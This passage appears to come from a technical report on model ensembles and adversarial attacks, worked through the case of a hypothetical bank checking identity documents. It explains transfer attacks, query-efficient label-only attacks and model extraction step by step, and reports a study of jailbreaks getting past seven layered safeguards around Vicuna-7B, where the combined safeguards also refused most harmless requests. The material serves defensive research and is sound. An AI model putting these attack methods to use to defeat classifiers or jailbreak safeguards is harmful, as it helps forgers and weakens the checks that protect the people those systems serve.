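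Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures where failures must be extremely rare, as in aircraft control. The bank can test this assumption more easily because its models fail often enough to count. If two models each had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 of 10,000 labelled documents, so a count of 200 would be clear evidence that their errors aren't independent.

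### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately, usually with the same design and data but different random starting points. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty as well as to improve accuracy. Ensembles often do both, but a single larger network may perform equally well. Abe and colleagues compared four copies of a small network with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly the same Brier score and tended to improve on a single small network on the same images.

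Abe and colleagues also tested the idea that members disagree more on unfamiliar data and so warn the operator. They divided an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of the members.

The ensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the members were equally unsure individually, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it added little to what the members' individual scores already showed.

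Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found a clearer benefit. On ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive with the ensembles at rejecting doubtful predictions, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at recognising images of kinds absent from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. The two studies are compatible because Hofman and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single network the same size as its members, while Abe and colleagues used a larger one. For the bank, this suggests that a deep ensemble would help more with an unfamiliar type of document than with a blurred photograph of a familiar one.

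Many developers now start from a large pre-trained model and adapt it to their task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that ensemble members adapted from the same base model tend to be too similar for combining them to help much. Running several large models is also expensive.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the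 questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The joint-failure formula gives a similar factor, 7.4, for two models that each err on 8% of cases. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent voters:

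effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Three models with ρ = 0.56 provide as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent ones, but this figure doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be. On one set of pairs, the majority was right on 93.3%, slightly above the models' average of 92%. On a second set of 300 pairs, it was right on 68%, below the average of 71%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This correlation measures how closely the sizes of the errors move together, so it can't be used directly in the joint-failure formula.

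Voting works even less well when the members differ in quality. If one model errs on 2% of documents and two others on 15%, the majority errs on 2.8% even when all errors are independent, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 language models. On average, the majority was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of its group on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting didn't always select the right answer, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

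Chen proposes measuring β, the share of questions that every model in an ensemble gets wrong, because a method that returns one model's answer can be right at most 1 − β of the time. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, so the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so choosing among the models' answers could improve accuracy, but the method would have to identify which model to trust on each problem. Estimating β from the pairwise correlations between models gave 2.3%, less than half the measured 5.2%.

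The task format also affects how much an ensemble can improve accuracy. Chen gave models 79 science questions in two forms. When the models chose from a list, at least one was right on every question, but when they had to write their own answers, every model was wrong on 10 of the questions.

Diversity helped when the members were about equally good. Combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Hossain and colleagues made a group's errors much less correlated by adding five small models to six leading ones, but the larger group's majority answer was right on 91.5% of the first set of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three-model group. The bank would probably gain more from an equally accurate check that uses different information, such as the data on a passport's chip, than from another model trained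 on the same photographs.

### Disagreement as a confidence score

The number of members that agree can serve as a coarse confidence score. Three models that choose between two labels can split only 3–0 or 2–1, so the bank could accept either every document or only those with a unanimous vote. Pugnana and colleagues describe two finer scores. One is the entropy of the networks' outputs, which is high when the probability is spread over several labels. The other is the average of the members' top softmax scores, which researchers proposed because the spread of the outputs doesn't translate simply into a chance of error. With either score, the bank could set its threshold for any coverage it wanted.

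Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet results show that such scores may add little when a single classifier already ranks its predictions well. They are more useful for language models, which often repeat the same wrong answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two each, in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They scored uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. At 80% coverage, the five-model score raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on questions that require combining several documents, and from 69.0% to 70.2% on trivia. It lowered accuracy from 75% to 73% on questions about common misconceptions.

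The method did best at flagging answers that one model repeated consistently but wrongly. It did worse on tasks with many valid answers, such as summarisation, because good answers differ too. Models with similar training data can also make the same mistake, which the score does not flag.

A second model can also check an answer without writing one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through another model and record the probability it gives to each token. They combine these into the perplexity:

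perplexity = exp(−average of log(probability of each token)).

If the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 1%, the perplexity is 100, which suggests an error. Gorbett and Jana measured how often a wrong answer received a higher score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. On multiple-choice questions, the average was 0.73 for the second model's perplexity and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

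The checking model doesn't need to be larger than the model it checks. When one 7-billion-parameter model checked another, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. The method was less reliable on trivia questions, where the first model's own perplexity was sometimes a better warning sign.

### Running costs and cascades

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training and storage costs grow in proportion to the number of networks, and that each prediction requires running all of them. Running them at the same time takes only as long as the slowest network but needs more hardware, while running them in turn adds their delays together. Upkeep also grows, because when a country redesigns its passport, the bank may have to retrain and test every network, then reset the threshold for the combined score.

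For the invented bank, the cost of running three models could still be small. If each model costs 1 cent per document, three cost $300 a day instead of $100 for one, and the extra $200 would pay for only 40 reviews. Computing costs matter more where each answer needs a large language model.

A cascade lowers running cost by calling further models only on hard cases. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) describes a version that needs no extra training. Several small models answer first. If they agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise, it passes the case to larger models, and so on until the models agree or the case reaches the largest ones.

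Chen measured a similar cascade in which GPT-5-nano answered each question five times and Claude Opus 4.8 took over when the answers agreed too little. The small model was right on 74.8% of questions and the large one on 92.1%. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than sending a random selection of questions to the large model at the same cost. When Chen added noise to the agreement score until it was hardly better than chance, the cascade's advantage fell from 12.1 points to 1.2.

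A cascade costs less when its small models share errors, but it also misses those errors. Suppose the bank runs two small models on every document at 1 cent each, and a 10-cent large model only when they disagree. Running the large model on everything would cost $1,000 a day. The cascade costs $295 a day if the small models' errors are independent and about $248 if ρ = 0.5. The correlated pair costs less because it disagrees less often, but the 263 documents that both small models get wrong never reach the large one. To find these errors, the bank would have to send the large model a random sample of the documents on which the small ones agree, which would cost about $95 a day for a 10% sample.

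## What an ensemble costs an attacker

Shared errors matter more when an attacker is looking for them. Two models may both fail on only 25 of the hypothetical bank's 10,000 documents, but a forger who finds an alteration that fools both can use it on every forgery.

### Why one altered input fools several models

An alteration that fools one network often fools others too, an effect known as transfer. The usual explanation, given in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025), is that different networks learn nearly the same boundaries between categories. A change that pushes an image across one network's boundary therefore tends to push it towards the others' as well.

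Images altered to fool one network often fail to fool others, and how often depends on the attack. Tao and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool one network, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested them on seven other networks. With a simple attack, the photographs fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and the others 9% to 25% of the time. With the strongest attack, the others were wrong on 37% to 83% of the photographs, and five of the seven were wrong more than half the time. A vote among those seven would probably stop the simple attack most of the time but often fail against the strongest one.

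An attacker can also prepare an input against several networks at once. When Tao and colleagues did this with three networks, their strongest attack fooled each of them at least 95% of the time. Photographs prepared on all three also fooled a fourth network, which had been through adversarial training, 67.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for photographs prepared on one network. Part of that increase may be because the fourth network shares its design with one of the three.

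### Preparation and queries

Attacking several models together works because an ensemble is itself a larger classifier with a single output. If the ensemble averages three networks' probabilities, an attacker who has those networks, or substitutes for them, can search for the input change that most raises the average probability of a wrong label.

Each step of that search runs every network, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of networks. A search of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 runs against one network and 10,000 against ten. An attacker who has to train the substitutes also needs computation to train each one.

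An attacker does not necessarily need more queries to fool an ensemble than to fool a single model. A forger who sends the bank a document gets one answer, whether one model or ten produced it, and the bank pays to run the extra models. If each model costs 1 cent per document, 1,000 probing documents cost the bank $30 with three models instead of $10 with one. *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security software, cites work that easily evaded ensembles of decision trees using only their decisions. An ensemble may still take more queries to fool if the attacker has to make a larger or more precise change.

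How much the extra preparation matters depends on how often the attacker can reuse it:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + preparation cost ÷ attempts that share it) ÷ success rate.

Suppose a forger targeting the invented bank spends $50 per attempt, succeeds 5% of the time, and needs $100 of preparation against one model or $300 against three. If 100 forgeries share the preparation, each verified account costs $1,020 with one model and $1,060 with three. If every forgery needs its own preparation, each account costs $3,000 with one model and $7,000 with three. Halving the success rate doubles the cost in either case, so an ensemble deters forgers mainly if it makes more forgeries fail.

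### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one, using adaptive attacks on three combinations.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, with fewer colours or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The specialists ensemble classifies handwritten digits with 21 networks, one trained on all ten digits and 20 trained on subsets of them. The third combination, which He and colleagues assembled themselves, rejects an image if any of its three detectors of altered images flags it.

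In its designers' own tests, feature squeezing told altered images from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy, but the attackers in those tests didn't know about the defence. The attacks by He and colleagues on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded on every image tested. The table gives the average distortion these attacks needed. Distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

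| Defence and images | Distortion without the defence | Distortion with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists, MNIST digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

All three combinations forced the attacker to make larger changes, but He and colleagues judged that the changes were still small and, on the photographs, imperceptible. Combining the components also added little protection beyond the best one alone. On the digits, reducing the colours alone raised the distortion to 3.86, and the full feature-squeezing system raised it by a further 23%. On the photographs, the attack on the full system found smaller changes than the attack on colour reduction alone, which needed a distortion of 0.95. An image that gets past the whole system should usually get past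 its components, so the attack on colour reduction was probably not the best possible one. Distortion figures like these come from the best attack found so far, and a better attack may need smaller changes.

Much of the ensemble's weakness arises because images that fool one detector often fool another. Images prepared against either of the first two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little protection against them. Images prepared against the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. An attacker can exploit this difference by starting with the detectors that are hardest to fool.

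*ATHENA* (2020) found that two or three ways of transforming an image seldom work against every attack, and argued for combining many weak defences instead. Its method trains one classifier for each of many transformations and combines their answers, for example by voting. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested transformation-based ensembles with adaptive attacks and concluded that the ensembles are less robust than expected.

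### Diversity training and randomised ensembles

Another idea is to train the members to be different, so that an input altered to fool one of them fools few of the others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains each network to give the correct label the highest score, but to spread the remaining probability over the wrong labels differently from the other networks. The members are still trained to agree on the right answer, because disagreement there would reduce accuracy. If an attacker raises the second-placed label in one network, a different label is in second place in the next.

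Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented this defence and 12 others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak or poorly matched to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they changed the attack's settings for the diversity defence, mainly by letting it run for more steps.

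Later methods combine diversity with adversarial training. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists some that train each member on inputs altered to fool the others, and some that make the members respond in opposite or unrelated ways to the same small change. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe that inputs on which the members disagree lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary. Their method gives those inputs more weight when training the other members.

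A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input, so it takes no more computation to run than a single network. An altered image that fools only one of two members gets through half the time. For any given image, an attacker's success rate against the random pick can't exceed the average of their success rates against each member separately, because the same change has to work against both. It falls below that average only when no single change fools both.

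*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than single networks with standard adversarial training when the attack was designed for the random choice of member. Earlier tests had suggested that the ensembles were much more robust, but they used the usual attack, which overstates their robustness. The ensembles' members must therefore have been weaker on average than the single networks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out when choosing a member at random can help and the best probability for choosing each one. At the bank, a forger could also resubmit the same document until the system picked a member that it fooled.

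### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that builds an ensemble inside one network. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and several of its intermediate layers each score the labels. The system adjusts these scores and takes the third-highest for each label, so one or two layers can't raise a label's final score by themselves.

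In the first tests, the defence appeared about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks, although it used no adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced meaningful pictures, as is common with networks that really are robust. For example, an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" generated cat-like features.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it again. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 test images, with the attack changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

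| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the test its designers used | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A standard attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with the effect of the noise averaged out | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Strongest adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The noise and the scoring rule had hidden the direction in which an attack should move, a problem called gradient masking. Some images close to the originals did fool the network, but AutoAttack couldn't find them. Testing the attack would have revealed this. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified version nearby, and the original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

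The defence did increase the computation needed to prepare an attack. The defence needs one run of the network per image, while one of the adaptive attacks used up to 400 steps with up to 100 runs per step, or as many as 40,000 runs for one image. Another used 1,000 steps. As with confidence-calibrated training, the longer search is a serious obstacle only to an attacker who has to query the real system.

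Attackers' tests can also be wrong. Fort, who designed the defence, found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

Companies that offer language models often combine several safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. They expect one safeguard to catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. Two were filters on the wording of the prompt, two were probes that read the model's internal activity, and one was a guard classifier, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text. The other two were an instruction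 reminding the model to refuse and a system that compared the answers the model gave to several scrambled copies of the prompt.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker prepares a different prompt for each.
- **Shared failure:** whether two safeguards both miss the same prompt, which is what the joint-failure formula describes.
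- **Stack success:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and compared which requests got through. Two safeguards could appear to share weaknesses just because some requests are easier than others, so they also ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards. The correlation between two of these runs averaged 0.62, which serves as the baseline.

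No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the baseline. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard classifier, correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above the baseline, but by 0.026 at most, while the baseline varied by 0.094 between runs. Most of the correlation came from how easy each request was. So the safeguards were far from independent, but the study found no sign of shared weaknesses specific to particular pairs.

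To measure shared failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. The failures of one filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. The guard classifier blocked 786.

The guard's strength depended on the attack, however. It cut the success rate of the first family of attacks from 0.74 with no safeguards to 0.03. It cut the rate of a second family, which worked differently, only from 0.22 to 0.19. The second family had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget, so extra effort can't explain why it got past the guard more often. An operator who had tested only the first family would have thought the guard nearly sufficient on its own.

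Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack and compared the results with predictions based on testing each safeguard alone.

| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, all seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attacks that succeeded, without the guard | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Harmless requests refused, 100 requests | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Harmless requests refused, a separate set of 400 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

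Six safeguards combined, leaving out the guard, let through 57% of attacks. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced the share by only 8 percentage points. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

The false refusals are the more serious result for an operator. The prediction of 0.60 counts every harmless request that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. The stack also refused 23 of the 100 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model writes its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. With no safeguards, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was only 0.08.

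Repeating the study on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, was less informative. No attack got through all seven safeguards in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless request. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the attacks used single prompts, so larger models or longer conversations could give different results. The gap between predicted and measured performance is also a reason for the bank to test its whole identity check at once instead of multiplying the success rates of its parts.

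### Results from security classifiers

An ensemble can make it harder for an attacker to hide vulnerabilities in software. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, rewrote vulnerable code in ways that left its behaviour unchanged and looked natural to programmers. The rewritten code evaded three vulnerability-detection models 33%, 36% and 53% of the time, and a majority vote of the three 16.9% of the time.

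But the vote increased false alarms by 55.9% and lowered precision by 6.6% compared with one of the models alone, probably because the other two raised more false alarms than it did. Rath and colleagues warn that this many false alarms may be unacceptable in practice. If the bank's wrongful refusals rose by the same proportion, from 495 to 772 a day, the extra 277 would cost $13,850 a day. The vote would have to stop at least 14 more forgeries a day to cover that cost.

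The vote may also reduce evasion by less than it seems to, because its rate appears to be measured differently. The rates for single models are shares of vulnerable functions, each of which the attacker could rewrite in many ways, while the rate for the vote appears to be a share of the rewritten samples. An attacker needs only one version of a function to get through. Adversarial training did better, cutting one model's evasion rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the test set had only 40 functions and the model had almost twice as much training data.

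In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested transfer attacks on models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Alatawi used eight attacks to prepare malicious records against one neural network, then tried the records on 15 models and several ensembles. The plain ensembles combined nine models of different kinds, including the network used to prepare the attacks. They let through between 52% and 60% of the altered records, compared with an average of 56% for single models. Attacks like these should mostly fail if an ensemble's members have different weaknesses, a point *Beware the Black-Box* makes about diversity training.

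Two of the transfer attacks got past the plain ensembles at least 95% of the time, and two others did so 13% of the time or less. The ensembles' protection therefore depended heavily on the attack, and an operator can't choose which attacks forgers will use.

Adding adversarial training helped much more. Single models trained on altered records let through 0.25 of attacks on average, and an ensemble trained this way let through 0.03. Alatawi's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.41 instead of 0.56. Most of the gain probably came from the training and the choice of model. On a combined index of accuracy and resistance, where 1 is perfect, the best single adversarially trained model scored 0.95 and the adversarially trained ensemble scored 0.98. Alatawi used the same eight attacks in training and testing, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The attacks also altered measurements of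 the traffic instead of the traffic itself, so an attacker limited to real network traffic might do worse.

### When an ensemble does raise the cost

An ensemble is hardest to attack when its members are hard to fool individually and an input that fools one seldom fools the others. Hiding the members helps only against attackers who can't build good substitutes for them. Having to alter an input more hinders an attacker only where somebody looks at the input.

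The bank would do best to combine checks that a forger has to beat by different means. For example, altering a photograph of a passport doesn't change the data on its chip. Suppose that each attempt costs the forger $50, and that a forgery passes the photograph model 5% of the time and a separate check of the chip 10% of the time. If the two outcomes are unrelated, 0.5% of forgeries pass both checks, and each verified account costs the forger $10,000. If their correlation is 0.5, about 3.8% pass both, and an account costs about $1,300, compared with $1,000 when the photograph model is the only check. To find out how related the outcomes are, the bank can prepare forgeries against each check separately and count how many also pass the other.

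## How many queries an attack needs and what a limit buys

A forger who can't build a good substitute for the bank's checks has to learn from the bank's own answers. The forger gets one answer for each document submitted, so a rate limit slows the learning. The protection depends on how many queries an attack needs, and that number has fallen sharply since 2018.

### Learning from scores

Suppose the hypothetical bank showed applicants the model's score. A forger submits a fake passport and sees a 12% score for "genuine". The forger lightens a patch of the background, gets 13% and keeps the change. Darkening another patch lowers the score to 11%, so the forger undoes it. The forger can keep raising the score this way without knowing how the model works.

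Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe the general procedure using the margin:

margin = score of the right label − highest score of any other label.

The attacker makes random changes to the input, keeps each one that shrinks the margin, and stops once the margin is negative, because the model then gives a wrong label.

Other attacks estimate the best direction before moving. From an input x, the attacker tries many random changes u, each scaled down to a small size μ, and calculates

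direction = average of [(margin(x + μu) − margin(x)) ÷ μ] × u.

The attacker combines the random changes, counting those that raised the margin as positive and those that lowered it as negative, then moves in the opposite direction to the result. This takes far fewer queries than testing each colour value separately, which would require about 150,000 queries per step for a typical ImageNet photograph, one for each value.

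In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran both kinds of attack on an undefended ImageNet network, changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. An attack that estimated the direction from 60 random changes per step succeeded on 99% of photographs, using an average of 1,406 queries. Square Attack, which randomly alters square patches and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on every photograph, using an average of 74.

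### Learning from labels alone

Without scores, an attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to the input, because the label stays the same. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so the attacker searches there.

1. Start from a version of the input that the model already mislabels, even if the alteration is crude, such as heavy noise.
2. Find the boundary on the line between that version and the original by repeated halving. If the line has 1,000 positions, this takes about 10 queries.
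3. At the boundary, try many small random changes and record which of them keep the wrong label. Averaging these and subtracting the rest gives a direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Move a little in that direction, then repeat step 2, which now usually finds a boundary point closer to the original.
5. Stop when the alteration is small enough or the queries run out.

HopSkipJump, an attack from 2020, works roughly this way. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it uses more than 90% of its queries for the random changes in step 3. RayS, also from 2020, skips that step. It raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, reverses the change for a whole block of pixels at a time, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer.

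### From 100,000 queries to a few dozen

The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. Suya, Tian and colleagues were already pointing out in 2017, in *Query-limited black-box attacks to classifiers*, that attackers pay for each query and risk detection with each one. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, designed attacks that work with a limited number of queries, with incomplete scores or with labels alone, and fooled Google's commercial image classifier.

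Query counts depend heavily on how small the alteration has to be. When Debenedetti and colleagues allowed larger alterations, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump 1,752. RayS needed 328, although the size of its alterations was measured differently.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cut the number of queries further by choosing a better starting point. Earlier attacks often began with random noise or a uniform change. The new attack begins with a pattern concentrated in the kinds of detail, coarse or fine, to which image networks tend to be most sensitive, and which takes no queries to choose. The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack succeeded within a given number of queries, with the same 5% limit on changes. For the new attack, it shows the better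 of two versions.

| Queries allowed | RayS (2020) | Liu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 25% | 66% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 100% |

The attack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, which the researchers tested as ordinary paying customers. One version succeeded on 75% to 100% of photographs, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), which uses an image-generating model to alter photographs, needs far more queries, at 360 or 720 for each photograph.

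Most tests allow far more queries than a bank would. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 per image, a common figure, and Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500. A defence that fails after 5,000 queries may be adequate behind a cap of 20, but a test that reports only the final success rate does not show this. The first rows of the table are the most useful for an operator with a strict cap.

A query cap is more effective when the model is more robust. Against adversarially trained networks, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded within 1,000 queries on only about 50% of ImageNet photographs and 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Against transfer attacks, a cap limits only how many prepared inputs an attacker can try.

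### Hiding the scores

Returning only the label, without confidence scores, now gives less protection than it used to against attackers who want a wrong decision. Square Attack, which uses the scores, averaged 74 queries. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues averaged 180 in the run in which it succeeded on every photograph. The two tests used the same type of network and the same limit on changes, but different photographs. If the comparison is fair, an attack needs about two and a half times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

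Hiding scores does more against model extraction. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each of d measured features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Here w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is the bias. Rearranging gives

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each scored query gives the attacker one linear equation in the d unknown weights and the unknown bias, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others.

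Suppose the bank used a model with two features. The forger sends three inputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score returned | log(p ÷ (1 − p)) | What the forger learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | −2 | bias = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 27% | −1 | first weight = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 1 | second weight = 3 |

After three queries, the forger can calculate the score of any document without contacting the bank.

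With labels alone, the forger learns only which side of the boundary an input is on. The boundary is the set of inputs for which w·x + b = 0, and d points on it are enough to determine it. Finding each point to a precision of one part in a thousand takes about 10 queries, halving the search interval each time. The forger therefore needs about 10 × d queries instead of d + 1, or 20 instead of 3 in the example. Even then the forger doesn't know the scores, because doubling all the weights and the bias raises the model's confidence without moving the boundary.

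Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested model extraction on commercial services, using models they had trained themselves. On Amazon's service, they copied two logistic regressions with 650 and 1,485 queries, in 70 and 149 seconds, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack would have cost about 74 cents. When the models returned only labels, they could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but neural networks and models with several categories required up to 100 times as many queries.

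Extraction helps evasion because a copied model is an ideal substitute for preparing a transfer attack. Hiding the confidence scores increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, which delays the evasion attacks that depend on the copy.

### Returning distorted scores

Some customers need confidence scores. A hospital may want to know how sure a model is, and a payment company may feed the score into its own rules. Several recent defences therefore return a score but alter it to mislead attackers, without changing the label.

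Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the network's raw numbers by a random factor, drawn afresh for each query, before converting them into scores. Suppose a forgery's raw number for "genuine" is 2 lower than its number for "forged". Without the random factor, its score for "genuine" is 12%. A factor of 0.5 changes that to 27%, and a factor of 2 changes it to 2%. The forger can no longer tell whether a change to the document or a new factor moved the score. Square Attack succeeded on every image it tried against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and on 60% when the network used random factors between 0.5 and 10.

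An attacker can cancel random noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many queries. If the noise multiplies each answer by a random factor between 0.5 and 10, the factor's standard deviation is 52% of its mean. To measure a document's raw difference to within about 5%, the forger would have to submit it about (0.52 ÷ 0.05)², or 110, times.

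In a test that allowed the attacker up to 1,000 steps, attacks using one query per step succeeded 40% of the time and took an average of 47 queries per success. Repeating each query 5 times raised the success rate to 50% and the average to 1,287 queries. With 10 repeats, the success rate was 55% and the average was 5,164 queries. Randomness in a defence therefore works well alongside a rate limit, which restricts how often the attacker can repeat queries.

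With three or more labels, though, an attacker may be able to avoid the repeats. The random factor multiplies every difference between raw numbers equally, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. The attacker can divide the gap between the top two labels by the gap between the first and third, and this ratio falls to zero at the boundary. A bank whose model has only two labels doesn't have this problem, because there is only one difference.

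Other defences distort scores by a fixed rule, so a repeated query returns the same score and averaging doesn't help. The attacker instead looks for a pattern in the rule. An earlier defence, AAA, made the returned margin rise in some ranges where the true margin was falling. Fu and colleagues got past it by switching between lowering and raising the margin whenever progress stopped, which cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% on one network.

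Their own defence splits the relation between the true and returned margins into many short intervals. Within each interval, a smaller returned margin sometimes means a better forgery and sometimes a worse one, so neither strategy works for long. They tested four attack strategies against it, with up to 2,500 queries each. The best one succeeded on 39%, 34% and 19% of images on three networks, compared with 98%, 97% and 85% without a defence.

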